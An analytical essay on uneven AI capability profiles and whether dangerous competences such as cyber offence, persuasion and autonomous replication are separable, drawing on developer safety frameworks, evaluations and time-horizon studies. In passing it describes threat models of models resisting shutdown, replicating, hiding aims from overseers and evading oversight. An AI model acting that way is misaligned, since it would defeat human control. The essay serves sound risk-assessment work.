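# Jagged AI capability profiles and whether dangerous competences are separable

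## Dangerous AI competences and the uneven profiles of language models

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Through this training it learns to do many things, including writing essays, translating, answering questions and producing working code. In a further stage called post-training, the developer trains the model on examples and graded attempts so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and reasons at length before it answers. An agent is a language model running inside software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it take many steps towards a goal.

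Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, to measure what models and agents can do. The scores are uneven, and a model may do expert work on one benchmark but fail another that people find no harder. Such a model has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far stronger at some tasks than at others, usually judged against people.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer. It measures ability rather than willingness, because a model that can write a working attack may refuse to do so, and users sometimes find ways around a refusal. Results on these tests are uneven too, and the reason is unclear. The dangerous competences may be distinct skills, or the unevenness may be surface variation over one general ability.

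### Persuasion, cyber offence and autonomous replication

Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do with words. Teachers and campaigners have it, and most of its uses are harmless. Language models raise concern partly because one model can hold a very large number of conversations at once. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the AI laboratory's policy for managing severe risks, treats persuasion as dangerous once a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind labels that level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

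Cyber offence is the ability to attack computer systems. Attackers have to find a flaw in some software, write a program that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and often move through a network step by step to reach what they want to steal or disable. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers do not yet know about. Defenders need much the same skills, since they have to find the flaws before attackers do.

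Autonomous replication is harder to picture because it is a set of abilities more than a single act. OpenAI's corresponding policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep going and grow, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. In practice, an agent would have to copy itself to new machines, pay for them or take them over, and evade anyone trying to switch it off. The model must also do all this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks under other headings, such as cybersecurity. By that wording, a model that spread by hacking into servers would belong under cybersecurity. This condition separates the categories on paper but doesn't establish how far the underlying abilities overlap.

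### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

The image of a jagged edge comes from research on office work. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper on a field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a baseline task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 plus a short course on writing instructions for it.

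About half the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and carry it through to launch. They had 18 tasks, which included listing ideas, dividing up the market, and drafting a press release and a rousing memo to staff. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on average than those without it, and human graders scored the quality of their answers 32% higher.

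The other 373 consultants worked on a business case in which they had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given only the instructions and the files. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the course. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower. Yet their answers were rated more coherent, at 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 plus the course, against 5.86 without AI.

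These numbers are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also tested and adjusted the tasks beforehand until one set fell within GPT-4's reach and the other outside it, so the experiment shows that such pairs of tasks exist but not how common they are. It measured people working with a model, not the model alone. The frontier looks jagged by human standards, because tasks that consultants find about equally hard are not equally hard for the model. The phrase "jagged frontier" is still in use, and researchers have since proposed an index to measure jaggedness.

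### Early profiles of dangerous capabilities

Google's tests of Gemini 1.0, its leading family of models in late 2023, were an early attempt to examine the same models for several dangerous capabilities. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), defined dangerous capabilities as those that "could potentially enable large-scale harm" and covered four areas.

For cyber offence, the testers gave the models a command line and a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden string of text. The stronger models solved some entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. For persuasion and deception, the models talked one-to-one with human participants. For self-proliferation, an older name for much of what autonomous replication covers, the testers gave agents difficult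 tasks that involved acquiring resources and improving themselves, and the agents were not close to succeeding on most of them. For situational awareness, the fourth area, they tested whether a model would notice that it could alter the computer infrastructure around it when it stood to gain by doing so. Without hints, the models generally did not notice.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind devoted a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, to this programme of tests, and called the fourth area "self-reasoning". They concluded that Gemini 1.0 showed no strong dangerous capabilities overall, but flagged early warning signs.

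A profile like this was weak evidence about whether the competences are distinct. When a model fails most of the hard tasks in several areas, the differences between its scores depend heavily on how many easy tasks each test contains. The exercise was useful because it set the areas side by side, so that later models could be compared across them.

Comparing results over time was difficult, partly because the list of areas changed. The summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which Google published in mid-2025, covered weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (the risk that a model hides aims of its own from its overseers), but no longer had headings for persuasion and self-proliferation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels, but it showed some ability in all four areas and was significantly more capable in cybersecurity than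 earlier Gemini models. Its profile was uneven within a single area as well as between areas. In machine-learning research, its average was below the human baseline, but its best attempts on two tasks beat the best solutions written by human experts.

### How developers rate each risk

Developers have since written the one-by-one approach into company policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with published safety policies and listed capability thresholds among the elements those policies share. A capability threshold is a level of ability in one risk domain at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

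The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, judging that its risks do not fit these criteria, and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products.

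OpenAI also split up an older category called model autonomy. Self-improvement became a tracked category. Autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction became research categories, which means OpenAI is still working out how they would cause harm and how to measure it. OpenAI said it made the split because self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs different tests. Those are good reasons to split a category, but they are about harms and measurement, and nobody had discovered that the abilities are separable inside a model.

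OpenAI's risk categories also vary with a document's purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, which lists harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside cyber offence and weapons. The main framework may soon change too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

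Google DeepMind's current version, 3.1, from April 2026, has separate critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, but none specifically for replication. The closest is a lower, "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model could get round basic oversight. Google DeepMind also notes that assessing risk will necessarily involve evaluating "cross-cutting capabilities" such as reasoning, agency, tool use and scientific understanding. It therefore sets separate levels while acknowledging that the domains draw on shared capabilities.

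The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other listed threats develop very quickly. This matters for separability because several dangers could then arrive close together even if the abilities behind them have little in common.

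### The ratings of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, gave the model a different rating in each tracked category.

| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Builds working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal alone | Critical |
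| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help | High |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

Astra's profile is jagged in the sense that it has crossed some of OpenAI's thresholds and not others, but the three rows have no common scale. OpenAI set each threshold according to how harm might come about in that domain, so "High" in biology and "High" in self-improvement do not mark equal amounts of skill. The biological rating is also a precaution. OpenAI treats Astra as High based on tests that stand in for real laboratory work, and says that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.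 Judging how far apart Astra's abilities are requires the underlying scores.

A rating in one domain can nonetheless affect a whole model. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

Astra received a rating for only one of the three competences described above, cyber offence. The framework leaves out persuasion and still treats autonomous replication as a research category. Anyone judging how much to worry about those two has to decide what, if anything, the Critical rating in cybersecurity implies about them.

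If dangerous competences are distinct, a sharp rise in one may imply little about the others. They could then emerge one at a time, each detectable by its own tests, and a developer could prepare for the one that is rising while being reassured by low scores on the rest. If they instead share a core, a single reasoning ability that underlies performance on many tasks, a sharp rise in cyber ability is a warning about persuasion and replication as well. Low scores on those may reflect a poor test or a short delay, and several dangerous abilities may emerge within one or two generations of models, before anyone has built the safeguards. Wrongly assuming a shared core is also harmful, because a developer will then hold back useful systems for fear of abilities those systems lack.

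## How unevenness is measured and why it does not count abilities

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a jaggedness index, a single number for how unequal a model's scores are once they are compared with people's. They suggest tracking it across model generations, partly as an early signal of safety risks. The index does not count the abilities behind the scores, because one ability can produce a very jagged profile and two unrelated abilities can produce a flat one.

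### The jaggedness index

The calculation starts from a human baseline, which consists of the average human score on each task, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. The baseline can come from a sample of all adults or a sample of experts. Morris and colleagues think experts are the better choice for some practical skills, such as coding when the worry is cybersecurity.

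The model's own score, x, then becomes a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means the model scored one human standard deviation above the human average, and −1 means it scored one below. Z-scores put tests with different marking schemes on a common scale.

Models are so far ahead of people on some tasks that a single z-score could outweigh the rest. The next step therefore clips the z-scores, replacing any value above a limit C with C and any value below −C with −C. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example, which is close to the top 0.1% of human performance, and concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary.

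The index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

J ranges from 0 to C. A model has a J of 0 if it is two standard deviations above the human average on every task, or two standard deviations below it on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, and the human average is 6.24 correct answers (σ = 3.5). ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and the human average is 64.2% (σ = 22.8 points).

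| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tests, but it gained far more in visual reasoning, so the distance shrank and J fell by about 0.6. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, because a different pair might show the same two models becoming more jagged. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real profiles to later research.

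### One ability can produce a jagged profile

Suppose that a model has exactly one ability, g, which sets its score on both tests. The first test happens to be easy for models by human standards and the second happens to be hard:

z₁ = g + 1

z₂ = g − 2

The mean of the two scores is g − 0.5. The first score is 1.5 above that mean and the second is 1.5 below it, so J = 1.5 at every value of g, as long as neither score reaches the clipping limit. This is the same J as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though a single ability explains both scores here. The +1 and the −2 reflect the tests and the people who took them. Most people get a lifetime's practice at seeing and very little at contest mathematics, and that alone could make a model look weak at seeing and strong at contest mathematics.

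A change in J is just as hard to interpret. Between the two Gemini models, the z-score rose by 0.30 in mathematics and by 1.49 in visual reasoning. These gains could come from a single ability, if the visual puzzles were about five times as sensitive to it as the mathematics problems, or from two separate abilities, if Google had improved one more than the other.

Conversely, suppose that mathematics and visual reasoning depend on two unrelated abilities, and that a developer trains each one until the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Both z-scores are then 1, so J = 0. The profile is smooth even though the developer could have improved either ability alone. A high J is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for distinct abilities. Determining whether abilities are distinct requires other evidence, such as whether models that do better on one test also tend to do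 better on the other.

Unevenness can also begin in a component that many answers share. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment on an artificial task whose parts the researchers knew completely. To predict the next in a series of boards, a neural network had to work out a sum from the current board and keep track of earlier ones. The network learned the sums unevenly, which partly explained its uneven success at prediction, so failures that looked scattered partly shared a cause. Because the task was a toy, the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does in large models.

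### How the test changes the profile

Measured unevenness depends most on the choice of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded the answers of 41 language models to more than 12,000 examples of work tasks. The share of answers that were usable without edits ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, which is a fairly even profile. But the researchers had first used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time, which removed many of the tasks that models do very badly. Including one unusual task can add a sharp dip to the profile. A leading model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against about 90% for people, according to the newsletter TinyFish (2026).

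Benchmark builders often select in the other direction. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do in one or two years. A profile built from such tests will contain many low scores that are likely to rise soon.

Chance also adds to J, because a model's score on a limited number of attempts is partly luck, and luck spreads the scores out. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a paper on how language models play strategic games, tries to remove this effect. It predicts a model's strength on each game from its results on the other games, using five features of the games, and then takes the spread of the prediction errors after subtracting the part that luck would cause. This measures a narrower kind of jaggedness, surprises among similar tasks, which is still hard to measure reliably. When the researchers split the data for each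 game into random halves, the two resulting rankings of nine models by jaggedness had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

J also depends on which humans the model is compared with. In the Gemini example, the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the visual baseline from people in general. If the mathematics baseline came from all adults instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise its J from 1.5 to 2.0 even though its answers were the same.

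Test ceilings can distort J in either direction. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, because the average person is closer to full marks on the visual reasoning test. Its J would be 0.47, so it would count as jagged despite making no mistakes. Clipping can instead lower J. In the one-ability example, the first score stays at 3 once g passes 2, while the second keeps rising, so J shrinks and reaches 0 when g is 5. Someone looking only at J might conclude that two abilities were merging, even though the example has only one.

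Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can realistically reach, since it cannot reliably get a question right if the answer key is wrong. A review cited by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one mathematics benchmark to 42% in another. Refusals and tight computing budgets can also lower some scores more than others.

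The last choice is the scale, such as percentages or time horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The same progress can look small when measured by success rate and enormous when measured by task length. Mertens and colleagues found that success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In their data, success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, so a ten-point gain was equivalent to handling tasks roughly forty times as long at the same success rate. This is why they also report that task length doubled every 2.7 months.

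Task length is also an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Their statistical model gives each AI one ability and each task one difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian assume, without testing it, that a single ability is enough, so their model's good fit is not evidence for a shared core.

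### Uneven levels and uneven trends

A profile records levels at one moment, and two abilities at very different levels can still be growing at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found something close to this when it used published scores to estimate time horizons for each of nine benchmarks. In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months. For operating a computer through its screen or browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

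A constant ratio between two horizons works like the fixed offsets in the one-ability example. A horizon 50 times shorter than another is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of a little under two years, which agrees with METR's estimate. One underlying ability could produce this pattern if computer use were a harder test of it. But two separate abilities would also rise in parallel if developers kept putting more computing power and data into both.

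The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for many benchmarks and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some of the gap may come from a narrow bottleneck. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the right steps. Much of the gap has since closed. TinyFish, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best OSWorld score rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, compared with 72% for people.

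METR did find one clear difference in growth. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every 3 months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. These are different AI systems, so the comparison cannot show two abilities diverging within one model. For video, METR could not compute a meaningful horizon because longer videos were barely harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

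Growth rates are generally easier to trust than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's software analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks can affect the growth rate more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Parts of the trend can also depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, counted only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were progressing.

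Cyber offence fits the same pattern of unequal levels and similar trends. Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in June 2025 and found a horizon of about 6 minutes, doubling roughly every 5 months. The software horizon was far longer, at about 100 minutes, although Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later measured the trend with its own tasks and a stricter standard of 80% success. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every 4.2 months for software. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated the cyber doubling time at 8 months, so a comparison made then would have shown cyber ability growing about half as fast as software ability.

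The strongest models are now too capable for these tests to measure reliably. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With errors that large, two abilities could diverge widely before the tests showed it.

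METR's newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extend its work to tasks that matter for automating AI research. Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show gaps in the level of performance, but there is some reason to expect a gap in the rate of improvement too, because developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and much less easily on judgement. If judgement stayed flat over several generations of models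 while coding kept improving, that would be stronger evidence against a single shared ability than any jagged profile from one moment.

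## Four meanings of separable and the argument built on them

People who call two abilities separable may mean any of four things: that one can advance without the other, as would happen if coding kept improving while judgement stayed flat; that scores on one do not predict scores on the other; that a developer can train one alone; or that one is dangerous by itself. Anyone who argues from uneven test results that dangers will arrive one at a time relies on more than one of these meanings.

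### What each meaning requires

Two abilities are separable in scores if, across models, results on one do not predict results on the other. Researchers usually check this with a correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of scores have no straight-line relation. The result depends on which models they include. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, most abilities will probably correlate, because the largest models are better at nearly everything. Two abilities that correlate in that sample may be unrelated among models of similar size.

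In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell (2026) comes close to this meaning when she writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis that includes an irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. But if every model's score drops by about the same amount, scores on the plain problems still predict scores on the altered ones. A model can therefore do much worse on one of two similar tasks even when the tasks are not separable in scores.

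Two abilities are separable in time if one can advance across successive generations of the models developers actually build while the other stays where it was. They are separable by training if a developer could deliberately add or remove one ability in a model while leaving the other intact.

Two abilities are separable in use if a model with one but not the other can still do serious harm. This depends on the world as well as the model, because a human accomplice or ordinary software can sometimes supply the missing ability.

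Two skills can be distinct and still share a base, as walking and running do. They are distinct because a bad knee can stop someone running but not walking. But both rely on legs, lungs and a sense of balance, and people who walk fast probably tend to run fast too. The separation also goes one way, in that children walk before they run, and it is hard to think of an injury that would end walking but spare running.

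A computer program that plays Go at champion level and can do nothing else proves that a developer can build that ability alone. It does not prove that a developer could remove the ability from a general-purpose model, or that the model's skill at Go would stay the same while its other abilities improved. A collection of such programs also cannot establish separability in scores, because they would all score zero at conversation, and a correlation is undefined when one of the scores never varies.

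People learn to pick locks and to drive at different times and from different teachers, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. But a burglary in a remote village takes both, so for that crime the two abilities are not separable in use. They become separable if an accomplice drives, because a locksmith who cannot drive can then still take part.

### Why no meaning guarantees another

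The locksmith's case shows that abilities can be separable in scores, in time and by training without being separable in use. School subjects can be separable in every sense except scores. Marks in French and algebra correlate because diligent pupils tend to do well in both. Yet a school can drop algebra for a year and keep teaching French, a teacher can teach either subject alone, and a spy who reads French can do damage without knowing any algebra. Abilities can also be separable by training but not in time. If every school taught both subjects every year, pupils would advance in both together, even though a teacher could still teach either one alone.

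The reverse can fail too. When lamps first reach a village, people get better at reading by night but not by day, though no lesson could teach or erase one skill without the other. Something similar happens when a developer gives a finished model a new tool. In a village that has always had lamps, the two kinds of reading improve together and no training can separate them. Yet someone who reads stolen letters there can do all the harm by day, so separability in use doesn't guarantee any of the other three kinds.

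Scores can also mislead about change over time. Suppose two laboratories each release two models, and each laboratory's second model scores one point higher than its first in both hacking and persuasion.

| Model | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A, old | 1 | 2 |
| Laboratory A, new | 2 | 3 |
| Laboratory B, old | 2 | 1 |
| Laboratory B, new | 3 | 2 |

The correlation between hacking and persuasion scores across the four models is zero. The average persuasion score is 2 whether a model scores 1, 2 or 3 at hacking, so a model's hacking score doesn't help predict its persuasion score. Yet neither ability has ever advanced alone. If the laboratories differ only in the tools they give their models, and every known training method raises both scores equally, the abilities are not separable by training either.

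### The argument that dangers arrive one at a time

The argument for separability starts with test results and ends with a forecast:

1. Models' results on dangerous tasks are uneven.
2. The unevenness lies in the models and not in the tests.
3. If the abilities had a shared core, they would have risen together.
4. What held for past models will hold for stronger ones.

Therefore dangerous competences will arrive separately, and each will have visible precursors.

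AI capability profiles are uneven, but this does not establish separability in any of the four senses, because a single ability can produce an uneven profile.

The claim that the unevenness lies in the models is about measurement, and it requires ruling out the choice of tasks, luck, refusals and small computing budgets as explanations. Comparisons are especially hard when the tests differ in kind. A program can check whether a hacker has found the hidden string, but a test of persuasion relies on people, who may change their minds for reasons other than the model's arguments. Even a real weakness need not separate one competence from another. A model that gets the problem about small kiwis wrong is bad at ignoring irrelevant details, which could hurt it at hacking, persuasion and replication alike.

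The third premise moves from levels to growth. It depends on separability in time, so a profile from a single moment cannot support it. It is also too strong if "risen together" means that the dangers would have arrived at the same date. Suppose that a single core ability, g, rises by r points a month, and that each competence becomes dangerous when g reaches a threshold, t, of its own. Two dangers then arrive this many months apart:

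gap = (t₂ − t₁) / r

If the thresholds are 2 points apart and g rises by a quarter of a point a month, the two dangers arrive eight months apart even though one ability produces both. A defender of the argument can reply that the underlying scores would still have risen together. That is fair if the tests can measure progress at every level, but on a test where every weak model scores zero, g can rise a long way before its scores change.

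Bottlenecks can also hide a shared core. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the experiment with consultants, writes in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, 2025) that a system is only as functional as its worst components. In one of his examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve large reviews of medical evidence in two days, which would have taken people about twelve years of work. The model could not open supplementary files or email other scientists for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to take part because of them.

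In the simplest version, performance on a task is min(g, b), where g is the core ability and b is a narrow ability the task also requires. While b is lower than g, raising g doesn't change the score. Once a developer raises b above g, the score jumps to g. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that one competence had stalled and then risen sharply by itself.

The last premise is that stronger models will also show this pattern. Some of the best reasons to believe it come from *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave in October 2025. It is difficult to train models on work that is hard to check, such as business strategy, where the results may take years to appear. A user can give a model a whole codebase, but much of what an office worker knows is scattered across outdated documents and colleagues' heads. Other work is physical or involves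 adversaries who try to make the model fail.

These differences could easily make dangerous competences arrive at different times. For example, checking whether an exploit works is quicker than checking whether a conversation has permanently changed someone's beliefs. Parts of a single competence could also arrive at different times. Toner expects a gap between AI that can build a relationship with one person by text, which already exists, and AI that can manage a video call full of people with conflicting goals. But none of these differences requires separate abilities inside the model, because they concern the feedback and information that models get. They will also shrink if developers find ways to supply the missing feedback and information. Toner says that continuing jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with severe disruption soon.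 She advises paying attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

Even if all four premises are true, only half of the conclusion follows, because abilities that arrive separately can still arrive without visible precursors. Mollick expects jaggedness to last, but he also expects sudden jumps, because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. When a bottleneck breaks, he writes in One Useful Thing, "everything behind it comes flooding through", and "We won't get much warning". His example is slide decks. For more than a year, models had been able to digest a long document and decide what each slide should say, but they had to build the slides in code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator, its models could draw the slides instead.

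People also tend to read the conclusion in senses of "separable" that the premises don't cover. A developer who prepares only for the danger that is currently rising assumes separability in use, because the plan fails if that one ability can make up for weakness in the others. A developer who plans to remove only a model's dangerous skills assumes separability by training. Test scores from ordinary models are only indirect evidence about either assumption.

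### The argument that dangers arrive together

The rival argument also begins with test results:

1. Across models, scores on different abilities correlate.
2. General training lifts many skills at once.
3. Planning and problem solving serve every dangerous aim.

Therefore several dangers can arrive together.

The first premise is that the abilities are not separable in scores. The second is that, in practice, they are not separable in time, and the third is that they draw on some of the same skills. But the conclusion is about dates, so it holds only if dangerous competences in particular are not separable in time at the levels where they become dangerous.

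Correlated scores are weaker evidence that dangerous competences are inseparable than they seem. A large training budget can improve unrelated abilities together, just as diligence raises marks in both French and algebra. General training may also improve every skill but improve some far more than others. Even if a single core ability underlies them all, two dangerous competences may emerge several years apart if they require very different levels of it.

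The gap shrinks as progress speeds up. In the earlier example, doubling the growth of g from a quarter to half a point a month cuts the gap from eight months to four. If a developer releases a major model every six months, both dangers may then appear in the same release. Past gaps are therefore a poor guide to future ones if progress accelerates, which weakens the premise that what held for past models will hold for stronger ones.

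The case for joint arrival is strongest when weak planning limits all the dangerous competences. To break into a network, run a persuasion campaign or copy itself to new machines, an agent has to divide a goal into steps, notice when a step fails and try something else. Suppose a model's specialist knowledge is at level 6 for hacking and level 5 for persuasion and replication, but its planning is at level 2. By the bottleneck rule, it performs at level 2 in all three. Raising its planning to level 5 would raise all three competences to level 5 at once.

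But better planning changes little if the missing ingredient is specialist knowledge, just as an excellent campaign manager still cannot write an exploit. Whether dangerous capabilities appear together depends on which ingredient each one lacks, and that can change from one generation of models to the next.

### Whether general ability comes from a core

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had this disagreement in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They mainly argued about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but the answer depended partly on where broad ability comes from.

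Yudkowsky thought it came mostly from the architecture of a mind, meaning its basic design for thinking and learning. He pointed out that a beaver can't work out how to build a hive, nor a bee how to build a dam, but human brains can invent a huge range of things that evolution never prepared them to make. On this view, improving the basic design should help with many tasks at once.

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), Hanson also lists "a strong common IQ factor" among Yudkowsky's reasons. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which might point to a shared core. Hanson accepts the correlation but offers other explanations. Clever people may tend to have children with each other, abilities may complement one another, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have a design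 feature that others lack.

Language models have obvious candidates for such a general resource in computing power and training data, which can raise separate abilities in parallel.

Hanson himself expected broad ability to come mainly from a vast stock of knowledge and from computing resources. In a December 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he defended Douglas Lenat's view that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat had come to this view through his experience with a self-improving program called Eurisko. The emphasis on knowledge seems to favour separation, since knowing how network software works does little to help a system change someone's politics. But Lenat also concluded that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn, and computing resources help with every subject. So on Hanson's view too, several dangers could arrive close together without a shared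 core.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most developed picture of abilities as separate products. Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, theorem proving, computer hacking and military strategy. He expected that developers would build these, or readily could, as "substantially distinct computational systems", each calling on narrower services as needed.

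Drexler argued that even the work of improving AI divides into loosely connected tasks, such as chip design and benchmark development, none of which requires an all-round intelligence. He also distinguished learning from competence, since a developer can freeze a trained system before releasing it, and the system can still do expert work although it no longer learns.

This argument supports separability by training much more than separability in time. Drexler describes general intelligence as the service of developing new services. If that service becomes fast and cheap, many specialised systems can follow quickly, including dangerous ones. He warned that ordinary AI risks, such as abuse and economic disruption, could arrive sooner than people expected and perhaps in more acute forms. Today's leading systems are also less specialised than his picture suggests, because a single language model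 can translate, prove theorems and attack a test network.

### Sudden jumps and somewhat weaker predecessors

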